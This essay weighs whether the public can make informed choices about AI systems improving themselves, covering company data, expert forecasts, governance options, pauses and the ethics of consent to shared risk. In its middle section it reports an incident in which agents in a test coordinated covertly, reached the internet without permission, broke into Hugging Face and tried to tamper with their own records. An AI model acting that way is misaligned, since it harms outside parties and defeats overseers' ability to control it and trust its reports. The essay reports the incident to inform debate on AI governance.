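# Can democratic publics make informed choices about rapid AI self-improvement?

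## What the public would be deciding

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train better AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in the mid-1960s and called its expected result an "intelligence explosion". For decades it was a subject for theorists, but companies now plan for it and set target dates. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (2026), its report on how its staff use AI. The report also says that whether and how to continue must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks".

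No electorate has yet made a choice about rapid AI self-improvement. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly decide for themselves how fast it proceeds. Before others could have a say, they would need to know how the process works, how far along it is, what it might lead to and what they could do about it.

### The loop, step by step

Following a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and sharing them with colleagues. Until about 2023, people did nearly all of this by hand.

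One turn of the loop might start with a researcher's idea for making a model learn more from the same data. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps, writes the code for the experiment, runs it, monitors it for crashes and reads the results. If the idea works, the company uses it to train its next model. That model writes better code and needs less help, so it does more of the work in the next turn, which also takes less time. At the end of this process, models also choose the research directions in place of the researcher.

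Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the same thing in terms of labour. Better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which in turn produces better AI. The 22 authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years. They estimate that once models can do expert-level AI research for about what today's models cost to run, a single frontier developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now.

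AI self-improvement still depends on people. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal part of what the company's agents produced in the first eight months of 2026. In more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

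A public could sensibly hold different views on automated AI research and full recursive self-improvement. Automated AI research is AI doing work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do, and it is happening now. Full recursive self-improvement would need no human work at all, and it has not happened.

### What Anthropic measured

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's in-house institute in June 2026, is a detailed early account from inside an AI company. It describes how much of Anthropic's own work its Claude models now do.

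By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company suspects that this estimate is also too high, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

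Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 the best model achieved roughly a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 the best achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended project, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

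Anthropic separately tested whether a model can choose the direction of research. Its staff went through real working sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments at which a human researcher had taken a detour. They showed several Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It rated the step from the best November 2025 model above the human's 51% of the time, and the step from the best April 2026 model above the human's 64% of the time.

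For these percentages, Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, so a merely sensible suggestion could beat the human's choice. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic gives no figure for ordinary moments, though it would presumably fall somewhere in between. The judge was itself a Claude model assessing Claude's suggestions. The rise from 51% to 64% is stronger evidence than either number alone, because the moments and the method stayed the same.

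Anthropic released the account as it prepared to sell shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing in it along with a lot of sincere belief. Still, a company that only wanted to advertise would have left out the 20% figure. Later figures show the same trend as those from June. The share of research and development work that AI completed at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company data cited by Chan and colleagues. In November, an independent monitoring group estimated that development there was about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported.

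### What people hope for and what they fear

OpenAI argues that automated research would lower the cost of advanced intelligence, so that people everywhere could benefit. It says an automated researcher could also work on safety, including alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring benefits such as medical cures forward by years or decades. Anthropic expects the skills used in automated AI research to transfer to the rest of science and to make clinical trials more productive. It also describes companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw reasons to expect that automated AI research would transform the economy as a whole, but noted that others doubt it.

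The fears come largely from the same people. Chan and colleagues sort them into three groups, one of which concerns speed. Biological and cyber attacks, upheaval in the labour market and other dangers of advanced AI would arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. Some defences cannot keep up. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and deliver each dose of vaccine.

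Another concerns control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong and lose the expertise to recognize it, and a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successors. Chan and colleagues point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company outside the test, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. These agents were not improving themselves, but the incident is relevant because the loop would give systems like them more of the laboratory's work. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

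The remaining fear is that a company or government that ran the self-improvement loop first, perhaps in secret, might escape the checks on its power. Elections, courts, rival firms and rival states provide those checks only as long as no company or government can think and act far better than the rest. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki, whose company is building the automated researcher, hopes for a slowdown.

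### How far the experts disagree

Experts disagree about several separate questions and do not split neatly into believers and sceptics. A voter might side with different experts on each question.

One dispute is over whether AI self-improvement would keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow it: each advance may take more effort than the last; experiments need computing power and data that may run short; some tasks may resist automation; and some steps, such as a three-month training run, take time. They read the evidence as favouring acceleration despite diminishing returns. In one extrapolation, the pace becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and have no direct evidence on slow processes. They acknowledge these limits, though the paper's title might lead a reader to expect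 stronger evidence.

A second dispute is about what AI research consists of. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take self-improvement seriously, but they see a widening gap between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers, which has improved fast, and their performance on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that agents wrote. Chan and colleagues, however, cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Results on ordinary office work give some support to Kapoor and colleagues. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own tasks, and none met the standard for employees. Such results become outdated quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan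 to repeat their trials with newer models.

They also doubt that faster AI research would change society at the same speed. AI may find drug candidates sooner, for example, but clinical trials take years. They think the work begins with finding ways to test drugs faster, and they want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

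For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 of the interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People in the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and sceptics replied that such companies attract believers and have investors to impress. The sample was small and not random (182 people received an invitation), and the interviews predate most of the progress that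 Anthropic reported in June 2026.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive span decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

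These dates are compatible with OpenAI's date of 2028, since AI research could be automated long before all other desk jobs are. The dates may also be too late. The panel's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI's importance by 2040 would rank with that of electricity, 24% with that of agriculture, and 11% with that of the rise of humans. About 58% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

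### The options

Put as simply as possible, a public could choose among five courses.

- No special limits: developers go as fast as they like, under the laws that apply to any company.
- Disclosure duties: developers must report how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee it.
- Pacing: developers keep working, but hold capabilities below common limits until oversight catches up.
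- A conditional pause: frontier developers stop for a time, provided that each can verify that the others have stopped.
- A ban: the law forbids full recursive self-improvement, or the steps that lead to it.

Disclosure has the broadest support. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, and OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three indicators: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The stricter options also depend on disclosure, because outsiders cannot enforce a limit on something only the company can see.

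Pacing AI development requires a way to track progress. Pachocki has proposed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Developers would commit not to pass a given level of loss until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't account for the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on one kind of model may also redirect research more than it slows it. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power it gave to them fell by 59% in a week, but extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

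Anthropic said in June that it would join a conditional pause. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and someone would have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who rules on disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic notes, and whoever cheated could take the lead. If only one company stopped, the main effect would be to put another in the lead.

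The researchers in the interview study disagreed about bans and other "red lines". One said that the more concrete a line becomes, such as a particular test score, the less it relates to the danger that prompted it. Others feared that early limits would block useful work. The best argument for having no special limits combines that fear with a warning from Chan and colleagues that a government could use badly drafted powers to slow every company except a favourite. The opposite worry is that without limits, the question will be settled by default as companies keep releasing models.

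### When a choice is informed

A public choice among these courses is informed if it passes four tests: real options are open, the relevant evidence is available, the choosers understand it, and the result affects what is done. A choice can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a pause proved impossible to verify, a vote for one would fail the first test, because the option would not exist. A binding vote would pass the fourth test but fail the third if hardly anyone knew that automated research and full self-improvement are different things.

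There are several ways to put a question to the public. An opinion poll records what a sample of people currently think, regardless of how much they know about the issue. A mini-public is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to learn about an issue, discuss it and report a judgement. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and writes joint recommendations. A deliberative poll is a mini-public whose members answer the same survey before and after their discussion, so that organisers can see how opinions changed. Its members need not agree on anything. A referendum puts a question to the whole electorate without requiring voters to study it first, and the result may bind the government or only advise it.

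## Who decides today how fast AI improves AI

In the United States, home to the leading AI developers, company executives decide how fast their own research goes, and the White House sometimes intervenes. The executives follow written rules, but they wrote most of those rules themselves and can change them. No poll, citizens' panel or referendum has set the pace of AI self-improvement so far.

### How Anthropic judged its own threshold

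In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy setting out the protections required at each level of AI capability. It committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

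In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, that if one careful developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic may still pause whenever it likes, but it commits to delaying its most capable models in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have anything comparable, or when every competitor with comparable models can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

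Some people had relied on the old promise. In an online discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and said that outsiders should hold the company to it. But outsiders had no vote on the change. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Five versions took effect between late February and early July 2026.

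Two of those versions reworded the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic admits is hard to define. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or if it expects the pace to double, provided that automated research is a plausible major cause and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling means that one year brings the progress that would otherwise take two. Because gains multiply, if computing power and the efficiency of its use each triple in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold in that year and 81-fold in a year at double speed.

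Anthropic staff assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They tell the board and the trust afterwards, and need their approval of the report only when the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks competitors already create. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block a model.

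On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that the company based this judgement on its forecasts for later models and its general pace of progress, not on the performance of its existing models. A document dated the day before said that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because the document assessed one model, while the declaration was a forecast about Anthropic's research as a whole.

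METR had already studied the same question. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed employees, and estimated that development at the company had doubled in speed within a year, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR published the estimate on November 5, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic also made the judgement itself, though METR could inform it.

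To its credit, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast rather than waiting for proof. It did so days before selling shares. But the declaration did not oblige it to slow down. Under its policy for this threshold, Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports with outside review. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against malicious insiders, including a company's own chief executive, but does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

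The public also cannot remove the person who decides. The trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and the board can replace the chief executive. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust's terms, because they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as giving the founders control more or less indefinitely through a special share, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which pledges to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, but experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that this leaves it wide leeway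 to decide how to measure that good.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused part of its work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

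OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company says it also now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

These pauses weaken the argument that no company can stop unless its rivals do, though both were short. They also came after the agents' attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had its own reasons to tighten security. No US law required OpenAI to stop or to ask permission before restarting.

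OpenAI's board has the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman was back with a largely new board. Employees turned out to have more power than the directors over who ran the company.

### What the White House can do

Chan and Huamani report that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The administration went further in a June 2026 executive order, which called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

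Amodei thought it was too weak. On June 10, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought the government should require tests for several dangers, including automated AI research. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the government was in effect licensing models.

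The Commerce Department acted quickly and without a vote in Congress, so the executive branch clearly has some power over frontier developers. But it used that power on models that customers could already buy. Self-improvement takes place inside the company, where a model may help build its successor even if no customer can use it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further into the companies' internal affairs. Trump and the companies signed these voluntary commitments on September 29, 2026. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence.") On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by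 January 31, 2027.

Auditors can only check a company against standards, and the first minimum standards will arrive a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The accord is a voluntary agreement between the president and the companies, which can abandon it more easily than they can ignore a law. Trump can dismiss the officials who carry it out, and voters can hold his party responsible.

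### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei, who has as much influence over the pace as almost anyone, wants governments to limit it. In September he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could, within six to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

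When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also argues that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation.

The September plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, and the company has since begun working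 with embedded evaluators.

In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lifland quotes the first four at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and Parekh summarises all five in *AI* (2026).

- Risk assessment: companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
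- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer has to admit them.
- A speed limit: a company has to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
- Pacing: companies cannot train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

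The speed limit is the principle aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement, because a waiting period makes each round of AI improving AI take longer. A qualified government agency could extend the waiting period substantially. Amodei considers full recursive self-improvement dangerous and wants the limit to prevent it, but he thinks a pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

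He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He would keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points, though he criticises much else in the essay.

Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. It has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).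 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models. More than 100 staff are moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

These steps go beyond what Anthropic had told investors a month earlier. Mowshowitz understood that filing to mean that the company would admit evaluators but would not otherwise limit its pace unilaterally. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news. Still, Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and a one-day rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors would accept a long delay. Sharma suggests that a board should work out in advance whether the company could afford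 a 90-day delay while paying its computing bills and meeting its obligations to customers.

### Too little, or the wrong person to decide

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tried to estimate how much delay the measures would cause. In the group's model, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait postpones it by about two weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher. All these numbers are medians of wide ranges and depend on one group's assumptions. Comparing them is more useful than relying on any single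 figure, and the comparison suggests that what a company does with its existing models matters far more than when it starts training the next one.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would then add 12 weeks in total. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland's group also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

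Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries less about the speed than about who sets it. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his plan trusts the industry to regulate itself and favours rules that suit Anthropic. Banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf expects that without such compulsion, evaluators will either take jobs at the companies they assess, which can pay them far more, or be outmatched. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on Enron before the energy company collapsed.

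Part of this criticism has an answer. In September, Amodei had already asked governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere, and his November proposals would let the government block a model. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, unlike Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid to audit its accounts. But METR relies on the companies for access and for free use of their models, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

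Karpf's point about who writes the rules is harder to answer. GovAI notes that AI laws in California, New York and the European Union already build on company frameworks. Voluntary rules could be leading to binding ones, as Amodei hopes, or the industry could be drafting the laws that govern it. The companies know most about the technology, so lawmakers will probably need their help either way, but lawmakers can still decide for themselves what to measure and where to set the limits.

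On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers point to the promise it dropped in February. The accusation gets some support from Anthropic's own filing, in which, according to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it automated its research.

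Amodei replies that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that rivals then take more interest in those practices. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the better practices don't justify the added speed if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, since its rivals copy both its precautions and its speed.

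Employees of AI companies have joined the argument over pacing with their own open letter. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and the policy lets staff report violations anonymously and bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. OpenAI employees showed how much influence they have in 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back, but they did not make that threat over the pace of research. Many employees of AI companies also own shares whose value depends on that pace.

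### Whether existing powers are enough

One could argue that the present arrangement is good enough because company executives have the most information and can act fastest. OpenAI can halt a model in seconds, and Anthropic put off a training run without waiting for legislation, which even Amodei says moves very slowly. If the companies go too far, an elected president can intervene, as the Commerce Department's action in June showed. On this view, a new public process would mainly add delay, and it would also involve people who know less about the subject.

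This is a reasonable defence of leaving emergency decisions to executives, but a weaker one of letting them choose the pace over several years, because they are then deciding how much risk everyone else should bear for benefits that go partly to their own companies. Amodei himself wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process when they use the power to block models, so that they cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects the judgements to be contested under any process, but would still rather have the government weigh the risks than trust companies to do so in the public interest.

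The president's mandate also has a timing problem. Americans elected Trump in November 2024, about three months before Anthropic launched its coding agent and well before most voters could have heard of recursive self-improvement. They will next choose a president in November 2028, eight months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

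## Whose consent is needed to impose a shared risk

Before operating, a surgeon must explain what could go wrong and get the patient's consent. The patient can refuse, however good the surgeon's reasons are. Recursive self-improvement does not fit this model, because its worst risks would fall on everyone at once. If one resident of a town refuses such a risk and all her neighbours accept it, either she bears a danger she rejected or they give up a benefit they wanted.

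Shrader-Frechette (1998) notes in *Risk* that people largely choose individual risks, such as a diet high in saturated fat, while others impose societal risks on them, such as a liquefied natural gas plant. If everyone could veto societal risks, anyone could stop anyone else from driving through town or heating a house with coal. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates". Ignoring all refusals would be no better. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, most people think that a driver may not take a 1-in-10 chance of running over a pedestrian but may take a one-in-a-billion chance. A theory of consent to shared risk has to explain why the pedestrian's refusal would rule out the first risk but not the second.

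### Paying for a risk or sharing it fairly

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that nobody may violate a person's rights, even to bring about a better result. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. On the strict view of rights, even stealing a pin is a violation. That view sets no minimum size of harm, and it offers no principled way to choose a minimum probability either.

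Nozick considered letting people endanger others as long as they compensated anyone they hurt. One problem is that if anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay for it afterwards, everybody would live in fear, including people who were never hurt and so received nothing. Another is that a developer could compensate at least some customers if its model crashed a power grid, but could compensate nobody if the model caused human extinction. For the worst risks, the developer would have to pay people beforehand, and would need to find out what price each of eight billion people would accept.

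In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. He compares objections one person at a time and does not add up many small benefits to outweigh a serious harm. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many people are watching.

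By this reasoning, no amount of convenience for users could justify killing one person. A cure for a fatal disease is harder to dismiss, because a patient who would die without it has as strong an objection as someone who would be killed. Philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of death gives someone the same objection as certain death or an objection a millionth as strong. Treating the two objections as equal would rule out air travel. In his book, Scanlon allows useful activities that will predictably kill somebody, provided that people take reasonable precautions. Closely supervised automated research might meet that standard. Full recursive self-improvement would not meet it today, since OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get there safely.

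Hansson holds that everyone has a right that others not expose them to danger, and that, with rare exceptions, others may override this right only when the exposure is in that person's own interest. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) argues that exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, to a risk needs its own justification, even if the risk is acceptable in general. He later accepted such exposure if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic is a natural example because Ms Smith and other drivers endanger one another, and all of them get to use the roads.

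AI development is not yet an exchange of this kind. A farmer in Kenya imposes no comparable danger on the staff of an AI company, so what she gets in return would have to take another form, such as cheap medicines, a share of the profits or a say in the limits. To meet Hansson's condition, a company that expects its research to benefit everyone would need an arrangement that ensures the benefits reach her.

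None of these philosophers says how much risk is permissible. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder says that the attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights are no more than philosophical sketches.

### Consent through a vote

Since no principle settles how much risk is acceptable, democratic theorists look for a fair procedure for deciding. Thomas Christiano argues that people disagree deeply about what justice requires and that everyone tends to mistake their own interests for the common good. In his view, giving each person an equal say is how a society can visibly treat its members as equals under these conditions, so someone who overrides the result puts her own judgement above everyone else's.

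David Estlund thinks a procedure must do more than treat people equally for its decisions to have authority. A coin toss also treats people equally, yet few would let one decide whether to go to war. For Estlund, a democratic decision has authority because the procedure tends to do better than chance and because people can accept it from any reasonable point of view. He denies that citizens who know more are entitled to rule, since the rest can reasonably dispute who the experts are. His account depends on voters doing better than chance, which is doubtful for a subject few of them have studied.

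Estlund also argues that refusing authority does not free someone from it if the refusal is wrong. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger wrongly refuses to accept her authority, so he is still bound by it. If it would be equally wrong for the resident to refuse a fair way of deciding about a shared danger, then a vote could bind her even though she never agreed to hold one. She would lose her veto but could still insist on a fair procedure, whereas a decision by a company's executives gives her no procedure.

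Voting may also have a practical advantage. Developers and governments in a race find it hard to trust one another, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a public process can help one of them show that its intentions are benign.

### People who bear the risk but have no vote

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended this principle in 2007. A decision's actual effects depend on what the voters decide, so nobody can use them to choose the voters in advance. Goodin concluded that everyone who could be affected by any possible decision should have a vote, which means almost everyone in the world on almost every question.

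Recursive self-improvement could put nearly everyone in the world at risk, because a swarm of agents that took over the internet would not stop at a border. Seeking everyone's consent therefore makes more sense here than for a local tax, where it would sound absurd. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly informed American referendum would leave out the other 96%. Many of those people live in China, the other main developer of advanced AI, and cannot vote their government out.

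A rival principle gives a say only to the people whom a decision-maker can force to obey. It would limit a vote on American AI law roughly to people in the United States, and it has the advantage of matching existing elections. But it would exclude a Kenyan farmer, because the United States does not coerce her when it merely permits a company to endanger her. If the vote stays national, protection of her interests would have to depend on treaties, compensation or a new body such as a global assembly chosen by lottery.

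Future people cannot vote. They have an enormous stake in avoiding a permanent catastrophe, though philosophers dispute whether people who never come to exist lose anything. A two-year delay in a technology would matter far less to someone born in 2150 than to a patient who is dying now. Today's voters have a conflict of interest because they would enjoy the early benefits of moving fast, while later generations would live with most of any lasting damage.

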